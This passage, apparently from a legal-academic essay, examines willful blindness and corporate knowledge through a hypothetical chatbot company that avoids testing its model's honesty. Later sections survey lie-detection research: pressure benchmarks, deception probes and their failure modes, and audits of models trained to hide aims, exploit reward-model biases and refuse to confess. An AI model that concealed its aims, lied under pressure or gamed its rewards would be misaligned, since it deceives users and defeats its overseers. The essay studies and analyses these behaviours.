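The Seventh Circuit applied a similar test in August 2026 to a business owner who had ignored her staff. Her situation is closer to the chatbot case than the fryer and marijuana cases are. Law.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026) reproduces the opinion. Musselman's Illinois clinic stuck small pain-relief devices on patients' ears and billed Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, under a code for surgically implanted devices. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which cost the clinic $500 at most. Six employees separately questioned the code. Musselman told one of them to "stay in [his] lane" and threw away another's research. She asked a consultant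 about the code, but the devices' manufacturer had recommended him.

Musselman argued on appeal that the evidence showed either direct knowledge or negligence, not willful blindness. The court disagreed, relying on the warning signs, the obvious questions she had failed to ask despite her heightened obligations as owner, and her habit of consulting people with an interest in the answer. Her conduct was less blatant than hiding a copied fryer from a lawyer. Repeated warnings from staff seem to count for a lot, perhaps because each one makes it harder to believe that the person in charge was merely incurious.

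### False statements and the premium on ignorance

In American defamation law, a public official who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite.

In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a failure to investigate was not enough to show recklessness. St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television a union member's accusations, which falsely implicated a deputy sheriff in crime. He hadn't checked them with people in the union's office who might have known the truth, and the state's courts found him reckless. The justices reversed because nothing showed that he "in fact entertained serious doubts" about what he read out.

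The U.S. Supreme Court conceded that critics might say this standard "puts a premium on ignorance" and encourages irresponsible publishers not to inquire. It accepted this risk because people who feared liability for honest mistakes might stop talking about public officials. Justice Abe Fortas, dissenting, thought St. Amant had a duty to check before accusing a man of a crime. The majority's reasoning is much weaker for a chatbot that gives drug advice, because the public would lose less if a company checked its product before selling it.

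The justices left juries free to disbelieve a publisher who claims good faith, for example when the publisher made up the story, took it from an anonymous phone call or should have found it wildly improbable. It is unclear how this would apply to chatbots. A chatbot can make up an accusation that no employee ever sees, so perhaps nobody at the company could have had serious doubts about it.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper publisher lost because it hadn't checked a story. A week before a local election in Ohio, the newspaper reported a woman's claim that the candidate it opposed had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for their help in a bribery investigation. The newspaper never interviewed the sister, the most important witness in that investigation, and its editorial director didn't listen to taped interviews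 about the story. A jury awarded the candidate $200,000.

The justices held that even an extreme departure from professional standards doesn't prove actual malice by itself. The newspaper's staff had given innocent reasons for their omissions, testifying that the candidate had failed to put them in touch with the sister and that the tapes would have told them nothing new. The jury must have rejected this testimony, and the justices upheld the award. Past Paper Hero's *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton*, a summary for law students, distinguishes an unreasonable failure to investigate, which is not actual malice by itself, from a deliberate choice not to consult obvious sources, which can be evidence of it.

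*Global-Tech* and *Harte-Hanks* come from different areas of law, but the reasoning is much the same. In each case, the defendant skipped or spoiled an easy check, and its innocent explanation failed. A defendant with a believable explanation has a good chance of avoiding liability. The chatbot company has a believable explanation for not running its test, because the test would cost $1 million and take a few weeks.

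Ignorance is a weaker defense under the False Claims Act, which lets the U.S. government recover money from people who make false claims for payment. Congress defined "knowingly" in the act to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance, and reckless disregard of the truth. A court therefore doesn't have to decide for itself whether ignorance is a form of knowledge, as Kennedy objected that the Court had done in *Global-Tech*.

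The Supreme Court explained these terms in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of reporting inflated "usual and customary" prices to public health programs while charging many customers much less. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way, whatever they had believed at the time. The justices unanimously rejected this defense and held that liability depends on what the defendants actually thought. They described deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to find out whether it is true.

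A "substantial risk" is easier to prove than a "high probability", and a 30% chance of a dangerous fault might well count as substantial. Suppose the chatbot company sold its product to a veterans' hospital under a contract that promised honest answers. If its managers had seen the engineer's warning and avoided running the test, they could be liable under the act even though they would not be under *Global-Tech*. But *SuperValu* also helps some defendants, because if liability depends on what the managers actually thought, those who never had a suspicion are safe.

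### Four versions of the chatbot company

If a user with a liver injury sues the company under a law that requires knowledge, and the court applies the *Global-Tech* test, the outcome depends on how the company came to be ignorant.

If nobody at the company ever thought of testing, the company wasn't willfully blind. The managers had no belief about the fault, so they couldn't have been avoiding confirmation of it. The user's lawyer might argue that they must have suspected something. In *Giovanetti*, the court allowed testimony from another gambler who had guessed, from facts that Janis also knew, what the house was for. Engineers from rival companies could likewise testify that anyone who trains a model on users' ratings expects it to flatter people. But this would prove at most that the managers knew of a general tendency, not that they thought it highly probable that this chatbot was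 giving drug advice that the model represented as false.

A company that canceled a planned test after a warning has clearly acted, so the dispute would be about what its managers believed and why they canceled. The justices in *Global-Tech* attached no number to "high probability", but managers who put the chance at 30% would probably avoid a finding of willful blindness, even if they canceled the test purely out of fear of the result. If the engineer had first tried ten questions and the chatbot had contradicted itself on eight of them, managers who then canceled the full test would look a lot like Pentalpha. They would probably blame the budget or the launch date, but a message telling the engineer to stop creating evidence could discredit that explanation. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to cancel early, before a preliminary result turns a suspicion into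 a strong belief.

The company that built no testing capacity is harder to assess. Its founders hired no evaluators, kept no logs of conversations and chose a model design that is hard to probe. These were deliberate actions, and courts have sometimes held it against defendants that they built systems they could not monitor. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003), the operators of a file-sharing service argued that encryption prevented them from knowing what their users were copying. The Seventh Circuit treated this as willful blindness. But the operators had every reason to expect piracy, and their own tutorial used copyrighted music as its examples. The chatbot company's founders made their choices before the chatbot existed, when they could hardly have thought it highly probable that it would misstate a particular fact about acetaminophen.

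The timing is a problem for the user's lawyer even if strong warnings arrive later. Under the *Global-Tech* test, a defendant must already believe a fact is probable when acting to avoid learning it. The founders acted before they had that belief. Their successors may not need to do anything to stay ignorant once they have it, because the company has no means of testing. A court could still find that they cut off their normal curiosity, as the shipper did, but they would reply that they had no way to check. They would lose this advantage if somebody proposed building a test and they refused for fear of what it would show.

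If the company ran the test and kept no record, whoever saw the result has actual knowledge, not willful blindness, and the law often attributes that knowledge to the company. The user must still prove it, usually by questioning the engineers under oath. If the company destroyed the record, a jury may infer knowledge from the attempt to eliminate the evidence of it, as Kennedy noted in his *Global-Tech* dissent. A manager who tells the engineer to run the test but never to report the answer is willfully blind if the engineer's earlier warnings were strong enough.

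Other rules cover some companies that this test does not. The Model Penal Code does not require an act of avoidance. The False Claims Act requires only awareness of a substantial risk, but it applies only if the company makes a false claim for government money.

| Version of the company | *Global-Tech* test | Model Penal Code | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thought of testing | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
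| Canceled a test after a warning | Liable if its managers thought the fault highly probable and canceled to avoid confirming it | Liable if its managers thought the fault highly probable, whatever their reason for canceling | Liable if its managers saw a substantial risk |
| Built no testing capacity | Probably escapes | Liable once warnings convince its managers that the fault is highly probable | Liable once its managers see a substantial risk and claim payment anyway |
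| Tested but kept no record | Liable if the user can prove that it knew | Liable if prosecutors can prove that it knew | Liable if the government can prove that it knew |

The table leaves out the other things a claimant must prove, such as harm. It also leaves out the code's exception for managers who sincerely believe there is no fault.

Early, general ignorance is the hardest kind to treat as knowledge because all of these rules depend on what somebody believed. A company that collects little information gives its managers few reasons to believe anything in particular, and gives a jury few documents from which to infer their beliefs. There are also many innocent explanations at that stage, since a young company has little money and hasn't tested most of its product for anything.

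Courts had reasons to define willful blindness narrowly. Glanville Williams, a criminal law scholar quoted in *Jewell*, reserved the term for a person who suspected the fact, realized that it was probable and refrained from "obtaining the final confirmation" so as to be able to deny knowledge. He thought that any wider definition would make willful blindness indistinguishable from negligence. His definition works well for Jewell, who only had to look in one compartment. Honesty research has no such obvious last step. A company has to suspect a problem, design questions, run them and interpret the answers, and it can stop at any point. If it stops at the beginning, it never refuses a final confirmation. Courts could still hold it liable under a duty to investigate, but that duty would be separate from the duty not to lie knowingly.

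### Scoring what a company could have found out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure corporate knowledge by how quickly and reliably a company could establish a fact. If an AI system can search a company's records in seconds, Perrier argues, the company has a much weaker excuse for not knowing what is in them. Each possible check on a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

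score = 1 / (1 + *T*/τ) × (1 − ε)

*T* is the average time the check takes, τ is a reference time that depends on the context, and ε is the chance that the check goes wrong. A check can go wrong because it retrieves the wrong documents, because an AI system misstates what they contain or because the final verification fails. If these errors are independent,

ε = 1 − (1 − ε_retrieval)(1 − ε_generation)(1 − ε_verification)

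A company's score for a fact is the score of its best available check. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which depends on the legal standard and the stakes.

Perrier simulated two companies with the same 62 invented documents, some of which described wrongdoing in euphemisms. One company combined a search by meaning with a language model, and in the willful blindness scenario it found the answer without error in 2.12 seconds. It scored 0.83, above the threshold of 0.7. The published scores imply a reference time of 10 seconds, which makes the calculation 1/(1 + 2.12/10) × (1 − 0) = 0.83. The other company searched for keywords, missed the relevant documents and scored 0.

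Perrier treats ignoring a check with a score close to 1 as evidence of willful blindness. In one example, a data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect during a drug trial and proposes a simple statistical test. Her manager, who fears the drug won't be approved, tells her to stick to the original analysis plan. The test would have been quick and reliable, so the company can't plausibly blame its ignorance on the difficulty of finding out.

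The formula has no term for what the managers believed. A two-second check with no errors scores 0.83 whether they are almost sure of the fact or have never thought about it. Perrier does define willful blindness as involving awareness of a high probability, and each example includes a warning, but the score measures neither that awareness nor deliberate avoidance. There are many quick, reliable checks that a company never runs because nobody has a reason to, and courts wouldn't call it willfully blind to all the answers.

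A high score is still useful evidence about motive. Sham and the Ohio newspaper lost because their innocent explanations failed, and expense is the most natural explanation for not running a test. The chatbot company can plausibly claim it had better uses for $1 million. If a reliable honesty evaluation cost a few hundred dollars and took an afternoon, a jury that had heard about the engineer's warning would be much less likely to believe that the company skipped it because of the expense.

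The score also depends heavily on the reference time, which a court would have to choose. Suppose the company's honesty evaluation takes three weeks and is wrong 10% of the time. With a reference time of 12 weeks, the score is 1/(1 + 3/12) × 0.9 = 0.72, just above Perrier's threshold, so the company counts as able to know about the fault. With a reference time of six weeks, the score falls to 0.6 and the company no longer counts as able to know.

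If the score covers only checks that a company already has, a company that builds none scores 0, just as the company with the poor keyword search did. Perrier suggests that a regulator could treat relying on such a search as a deliberate choice to avoid knowledge. Perrier also gives the example of a bank that is held responsible for failing to build a fraud detection system that its competitors already use. The same reasoning would apply to the chatbot company with no testing capacity, but as constructive knowledge, which requires no proof that its managers suspected anything.

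## Is choosing not to know as blameworthy as knowing?

A court that treats willful blindness as knowledge convicts willfully ignorant and knowing wrongdoers of the same crime. Judges usually defend this with the equal culpability thesis, which holds that the two are equally blameworthy. The legal theorist Alexander Sarch, who has written a book about the thesis, observes that courts often invoke it but rarely examine it.

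In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch (2019) gives the example of a chief executive who suspects his middle managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to raise the subject again. The tests are indeed fraudulent. If prosecutors charged him with aiding the fraud, it would not help him to say that he had only suspected it.

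Sarch states the thesis by imagining two people who commit the same act and differ in only one respect. One knows the incriminating fact. The other seriously suspects it but has deliberately failed to take reasonably available steps to find out. In its broadest form, the thesis is that the ignorant person is at least as blameworthy as the knowing one. The two must be otherwise identical because other differences can also affect blame. A slightly careless accountant may be no worse than a secretary whose boss bullied her into knowingly helping with a fraud, but that doesn't justify treating the accountant as if he knew about a client's fraud.

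Suppose the chatbot company and a rival sell medical chatbots with the same fault, and managers at both put the chance of the fault at 30%. The chatbot company cancels its honesty evaluation because the result could be used in court. The rival skips its own because the method is unreliable, costs too much, or requires staff to read users' private conversations about their health. Both chatbots keep giving the same bad advice about acetaminophen. The broadest form of the thesis ignores motives, so it implies that the rival is as blameworthy as a developer that knew, provided the test was reasonably available. That seems too harsh, and Sarch rejected the broadest form as overinclusive in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014).

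### The case for equal blame

The best-known argument that willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge comes from the criminal law scholars Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce, who wrote that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that a plan was illegal. In *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), Husak and Callender replied that this shows only that willfully ignorant people deserve some blame, since dishonest people are not all equally bad. Another defender of the thesis had argued that someone who acts despite a high probability of committing a crime shows much the same indifference to the law's values as someone who is certain of committing one. Husak and Callender asked why indifference should be the only thing that affects blame.

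They suspended judgment on whether willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge because nobody had an adequate theory for measuring blame. They expected the answer to vary from case to case, with some willfully ignorant people less blameworthy than knowing ones and a few even more so. One of their reasons for leniency was that the typical defendant is a drug courier with a minor part in somebody else's scheme, whereas the organizers can hardly avoid knowing what they are selling. In an AI company, by contrast, the managers who run the business and collect the profits can easily be ignorant of what their model represents as true.

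Husak and Callender also thought that courts pay too much attention to how probable the defendant thought the fact was. In one of their examples, a stranger pays three tourists to carry a suitcase each into the United States and assures them that two of the three are empty. Each tourist thinks his own suitcase is probably empty but has good reason to be suspicious, and Husak and Callender count all three as willfully ignorant. The chatbot company's managers, at 30%, are in almost the same position.

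On their account, a willfully ignorant person has a well-founded suspicion, fails to use "reliable, quick, and ordinary" means of checking it, and wants to stay ignorant to escape blame or liability. The rival doesn't have that motive, so it isn't willfully ignorant. The chatbot company might not be either, because although it has the motive, its evaluation would take a few weeks and may not yet be ordinary in the industry.

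### Would the company have stopped?

In *Contrived Ignorance*, the legal philosopher David Luban (1999) distinguishes someone who avoids knowledge so that they can keep doing wrong from someone who would have stopped had they known. The first person's ignorance does not change what they are willing to do, so it is hard to see why it should reduce their blame. The second person may be weak or cowardly but was not prepared to do wrong knowingly.

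It can be difficult to tell whether someone who avoided knowing would have acted differently had they known. Luban (2007), in a chapter also called *Contrived ignorance*, describes two businessmen who used forged leases to obtain loans for nearly ten years, with the help of an unsuspecting law firm. When their accountant discovered the fraud, the accountant's lawyer tried to hand a written warning to Joseph Hutner, the firm's lead partner. Hutner didn't want to see it. The two clients provided more than half of his firm's billings, so he might have kept working for them even after reading the warning, or he might have dreaded reading it because he would then have felt obliged to drop them.

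Luban's distinction oddly makes the chatbot company's blame depend on the cost of the fix. In the earlier calculation, a company under a knowledge-based rule would rather pay $15 million for a fix than $40 million in damages, so it would have stopped if it had known, which is why it avoided the test. If the fix had cost $50 million, the company would have carried on, and the distinction would make it more blameworthy. One solution is to ask what the company would have done if it had known and faced no penalty. A company that cares only about money would then have left the fault alone. This seems a fairer measure of blame, but a jury would have to guess how managers would have behaved in circumstances they never faced.

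### How badly did the company fail to inform itself?

Sarch's own answer starts from the idea that people are culpable for an action to the extent that it shows too little regard for other people's legally protected interests. Willfully ignorant people are at least reckless, since they go ahead despite their suspicions. To reach the level of knowing wrongdoers, they need some further fault, and Sarch finds it in their breach of a duty to inform themselves. As Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, summarizes the view, the ignorant person is as culpable as the knowing one, other things being equal, if they are culpable enough for that breach. In other words, the thesis holds when

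blame for the reckless act + blame for failing to find out ≥ blame for the knowing act

The chatbot company's breach looks serious, because it passed up a feasible test while many users were at risk. If the rival's test would have been as cheap and reliable, expense is a poor excuse for not running it. But if the test would have been unreliable or invasive, the rival may have breached no duty. Sarch doesn't require a bad motive for guilt, so on his view the chatbot company's fear of litigation isn't what makes it guilty, although he allows that motives might matter at sentencing.

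The argument is weakest where it adds the blame for not checking to the blame for the act. A driver who speeds without having checked his brakes is worse than one who merely speeds, but he isn't necessarily as bad as one who speeds knowing that his brakes have failed. That depends on how much blame the failure to check adds, and it is hard to see how a jury could measure it.

In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) argues that existing doctrine deals with conscious efforts to stay ignorant but does too little about professionals who recklessly let their ignorance continue. An advantage of Sarch's approach is that it can cover companies that never quite decide against testing, such as a developer that postpones its honesty evaluation at every release, always meaning to run it next time.

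### Good reasons for not knowing

Some people choose ignorance and do nothing wrong. Hellman (2009) argues in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* that cultivating ignorance is justified for a criminal defense lawyer who suspects a client of perjury and for a pain doctor who suspects that a patient is lying about her pain. A lawyer who insisted on the truth might be unable to present the client's side, and a doctor who interrogated every patient would leave some honest ones in pain. Yet defense lawyers often have the same motive that Husak and Callender condemn. Luban describes how they preserve deniability by asking clients what evidence the police have, rather than whether they committed the crime.

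Hellman proposes that contrived ignorance is blameworthy when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. This test suits the case of the two developers better than a test of motive alone, but applying it requires examining the rival's reasons closely.

Unreliability is a weaker reason not to run an evaluation than it sounds. Suppose the evaluation catches only 60 percent of faulty chatbots and wrongly flags 25 percent of sound ones. A flagged chatbot would have only a 51 percent chance of being faulty, up from 30 percent before the test. But fixing every flagged chatbot would still reduce the average cost to society from $12 million to $10.1 million, before paying for the test. The evaluation is worth running if it costs $1 million but not if it costs $2 million. A developer that objects to a method's accuracy should be able to explain why a rough answer would be useless.

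Privacy is a good reason not to read users' medical conversations without permission, but it doesn't justify failing to ask the chatbot a few hundred invented questions. It excuses the rival only if there was no less intrusive way to test the chatbot.

Even fear of a lawsuit is sometimes a respectable reason not to run an evaluation. With the unreliable evaluation above, nearly half of all bad results would come from sound chatbots, and a developer might reasonably worry that juries wouldn't understand this. Not wanting to pay damages for harm it didn't cause is a much better reason than trying to escape liability for harm it did. The chatbot company can't claim that better reason if its evaluation is accurate.

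Hellman's proposal still faces two difficulties. First, a decision can be unjustified without being wicked. If the rival honestly overestimated the cost of the test, it made a mistake, and blaming it as much as a company that knowingly lied seems excessive. Second, a decision can have a justification that influenced nobody. Suppose the chatbot company's lawyers discover, a year after the cancellation, that the planned test would have violated users' privacy. The cancellation was arguably justified all along, but the managers deserve little credit for that.

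Companies can also invent good reasons after deciding not to test, so their other conduct helps show whether those reasons are sincere. A developer that calls honesty evaluations too unreliable to run is hard to believe if it advertises favorable results from equally unreliable tests. Objections about cost or intrusiveness are more credible when the developer looked for a cheaper or less intrusive version of the test.

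### The same penalty, a lesser one or a separate offense

If penalties should match blame, the positions lead to different treatment of the two developers.

| Position | Chatbot company (feared the result in court) | Rival (objected to the method) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest equal culpability thesis | Same penalty as for knowing deception | Same penalty, if the test was reasonably available |
| Luban | Same penalty if it would have carried on, a lesser one if it would have stopped | Lesser penalty or none, because it wasn't trying to avoid the truth |
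| Sarch | Same penalty if its failure to inform itself was bad enough | Lesser penalty, unless its objections were poor |
| Hellman | Same penalty, unless the choice was justified | Lesser penalty or none, if its objections were good |
| Husak and Callender | Separate, less serious offense, if a quick and ordinary check existed | No such offense |

The rival might still face a penalty for recklessness, because it kept selling a chatbot it thought had a 30% chance of a dangerous fault.

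Husak and Callender favor a separate offense partly because, like Kennedy in *Global-Tech*, they object to stretching a law to cover people who don't meet its terms. Many theorists believe a failed assassin is as blameworthy as a successful one, but nobody would convict the failed one of murder. Sarch replies that legislatures can pass laws that count willful ignorance as knowledge. He thinks they should do so only when the ignorant person's culpability matches, in type and degree, the culpability the original crime was aimed at.

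The offense that Husak and Callender propose would punish the failure to make reasonable inquiries, so a tourist who refused to look in a suspicious suitcase would be guilty even if it was empty. This could make smaller penalties effective. In the earlier example, the penalty had to exceed $183 million to make the chatbot company test if courts penalized one in ten faulty, untested chatbots. If they penalized one in ten of all untested chatbots, faulty or not, $55 million would be enough, because only 30% of them have the fault. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because a sound chatbot injures nobody, so nobody has a reason to sue. Husak and Callender admit that such cases would be very hard to prove.

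Husak and Callender would not extend the offense to everyone who runs a risk. Importers of legal goods from drug-producing countries must have realized that a shipment could contain hidden drugs, but Husak and Callender don't want the criminal law to make them search every shipment. Similarly, any AI developer could suspect that its model sometimes states a known falsehood on some subject. An engineer's warning about a particular kind of drug advice is a much better basis for punishment than that general suspicion.

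### When nobody at the company chose ignorance

All of these accounts were developed for individuals. In a company, one person may make a problem hard to discover without ever suspecting it, and someone else may later suspect it but fail to investigate. Suppose the chatbot company's privacy team deletes conversations after 30 days to protect users, the finance department cuts the evaluation budget in a bad year, and a lawyer who has since left told engineers to report safety concerns only by telephone. When a new engineer begins to suspect the fault, she has no logs, no budget and no record of earlier warnings, and she soon moves on to other work.

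It is hard to say whose motive, justification or likely reaction should count. The lawyer wanted to limit liability but had never heard of the problem with acetaminophen, while the engineer suspected it but did not want to stay ignorant. The privacy team's decision was justified, and the finance department's may have been too. If Luban's question is what the company would have done with the truth, the answer may depend on which manager learned it.

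The law has a similar problem attributing knowledge to companies. Diamantis explains in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* that the usual rule requires a single employee to have all the relevant knowledge, so the company automatically wins when the knowledge is dispersed. Companies can exploit this rule by spreading information so thinly among employees that nobody ever "knows" it, as Diamantis notes in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*.

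Some courts treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, most federal appeals courts have adopted this collective knowledge doctrine but rarely apply it because its soundness and scope are controversial. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) also finds that the doctrine appears only sporadically.

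The doctrine can easily attribute too much knowledge to a company. Suppose one engineer has seen the model treat acetaminophen and Tylenol as the same drug, and a customer service agent has read a complaint in which the chatbot called them different. Together, these facts suggest a known falsehood, but the two employees have never met. A large company's staff hold many pairs of facts that nobody has had reason to combine, so treating the company as a knowing liar would punish it for being large.

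Sarch would add up employees' knowledge on narrower grounds. He argues that preserving other people's ignorance is culpable, as is preserving one's own, and that a company should count as knowing a fact when its employees culpably interfere with the flow of information about it. In a University of Surrey press release, Gould describes his proposal to apply this idea to economic crimes in Britain when senior managers deliberately keep any one person from learning enough to be guilty. It would cover a chatbot company whose managers kept the engineer and the customer service agent apart for that purpose, but not the company whose privacy team, finance department and former lawyer produced the same ignorance without a common plan.

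A separate offense of failing to inquire could also cover that company, but only if the offense didn't require that somebody wanted to stay ignorant. A court would then ask whether the company had enough warning to justify a test and whether it ran one. The company would be easier to hold responsible, but for something closer to negligence than to lying.

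## What can a developer learn about a model's beliefs, and how can it avoid learning it?

Whether a company failed to make reasonable inquiries depends on which inquiries would have been informative. A developer can question a model with and without pressure to mislead, read its internal activity, audit it for hidden aims, or ask it outright whether it lied. These methods all find real problems but also produce errors, and a developer that would rather not know can exploit their weaknesses.

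### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues contains about 1,500 examples, with prompts by human writers that tempt a model to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) tabulates its six kinds of pressure, which include asking a model to defend a falsehood it has just stated or to continue a draft that already contains one. Applied to the medical chatbot, the procedure would go roughly like this:

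1. Ask three times, in neutral terms, whether acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug. Then ask two indirect questions, such as how much acetaminophen a person has taken after one 500 mg tablet of each.
2. If the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief on this point.
3. Ask again as a user who obviously hopes the drugs are different.
4. Have a second language model decide which position each answer takes, and count vague answers under pressure as evasions.
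5. Count a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral answers.

The last step doesn't use the correct answer, so the test measures honesty separately from accuracy. Among ten well-known models, the share of examples that produced a lie ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Those models are long out of date, but models in a later study with the same design did no better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that about 83 percent yielded to pressure and that stronger reasoning didn't ensure honesty.

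The test is better at measuring how common lies are than at identifying a particular lie. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, the automated verdict matched theirs 86 percent of the time, so somebody at the chatbot company would have to read the transcripts before concluding that the chatbot had lied about acetaminophen.

Some prompts also change what a model believes instead of tempting it to contradict its beliefs. If a user writes that her pharmacist told her the two drugs are different, a chatbot that agrees may be gullible rather than dishonest. Ren and colleagues left such prompts out, but real patients often write them, so a test built from real conversations would mix gullibility with dishonesty.

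The benchmark also doesn't count it as a lie when a chatbot internally registers a dangerous drug combination but doesn't mention it, although such silence can do as much harm as a lie. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between the hazards researchers could detect in a model's internal activity and those reflected in its output.

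### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The *h* values are the model's activity, and researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples they have labeled honest or dishonest. The developer flags a statement if its score passes a threshold, which researchers often set to flag only 1 percent of ordinary answers.

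Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential deception probe in 2025. They paired simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. A common measure for such probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest statement, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for this probe on kinds of deception it hadn't been trained on.

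Its catch rate has held up less well. The original paper reported that at least 96 percent of lies were caught, with 1 percent false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of Britain's AI Security Institute, repeated the work for *Did you lie?* and found an apparent error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the catch rate to 73 percent.

Cooney and colleagues also pointed out a circularity in this research. To test whether a probe detects lies, researchers need examples of lies, and to label a statement a lie they must already know what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the words by reflex, without expressing any belief.

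To solve this, they trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their other responses. One model believed its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. When the user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, however, it used feminine word endings. On models like this, the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's method had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 on models merely instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so a coin toss scores 0.5. A probe applied to the model's activity as it answered "did you lie?" scored 0.65.

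A probe may also be detecting something other than lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes, and every one failed at least one test. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They then gave the probes a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Most of the probes tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect disobedience. Such a probe could be dangerously misleading if used on the medical chatbot, which is suspected of going along with what users want.

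Better training data improves probes a lot. Von Klinski and colleagues built a simple probe from examples in which the true answer broke the instructions, and it passed all their tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. Only four months earlier, Cooney and colleagues had concluded that detectors couldn't support confident claims about what a model believes. The newer result doesn't refute that conclusion, partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that were apparent from the models' written reasoning. But a developer that rejected probes as unreliable in June 2026 would have had to reconsider by October.

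### A probe that scans ten million statements

Even a very good probe produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose the chatbot makes 10 million statements, of which 0.1 percent are known falsehoods. The company scans them all with a probe that catches 95 percent of the known falsehoods and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other statements.

| | Known falsehoods | Other statements | Total |
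|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 109,400 flagged statements, or 8.7 percent, are known falsehoods. Published probes can do much worse. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught only 19 percent of an AI agent's falsifications at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of neutral turns. At that catch rate, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged statements in the example would be known falsehoods.

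The company can still work out how common the problem is:

share of known falsehoods = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 1.1 percent, an honest chatbot would produce 110,000 flags, slightly more than this dishonest one did. It is safer to draw 1,000 flagged statements at random and check each one with neutral questions. About 87 of the flags should prove correct, which would be hard to explain away.

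The company would then be almost certain that its chatbot had stated thousands of known falsehoods. Yet any particular flagged statement would have about a 91 percent chance of not being one, and only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged statements would be one. The company would therefore meet a legal test of whether it knew that its product states known falsehoods, but not a test of whether it knew that a particular sentence to a particular user was one. It could truthfully deny knowing this about nearly every sentence it hadn't checked individually.

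This defense becomes much weaker once somebody sorts the flags by subject. Suppose 1,000 of the statements compare acetaminophen with Tylenol and 300 of those are known falsehoods. The probe will flag 285 of the 300 and about 7 of the other 700, so nearly 98 percent of the flags on this subject are correct. The company then has quite specific knowledge about one piece of drug advice, even though its knowledge about the whole product is vague. A company that wanted to keep its knowledge vague could report only the total number of flags across all subjects.

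A second check would also help. If follow-up questions confirmed 90 percent of the real cases and only 5 percent of the false alarms, 8,550 of the 13,545 confirmed cases, or 63 percent, would be real. This assumes that errors in the follow-up questions are unrelated to errors in the probe, which may be optimistic.

### Audits for hidden aims

An honesty evaluation starts with a proposition to test, so it can miss a fault that nobody thought of. In an audit for hidden aims, investigators know only that something may be wrong with a model and have to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 on a model they had built for the purpose. Cooney and colleagues describe it as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and refused to admit doing so. It also exploited biases that its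 training hadn't covered, which suggests it had acquired a general aim and not just specific tricks. The medical chatbot may have acquired a similar aim from its users' ratings.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

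With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The most effective tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped somewhat with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but little with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool meant to push the model's activity toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22 percent.

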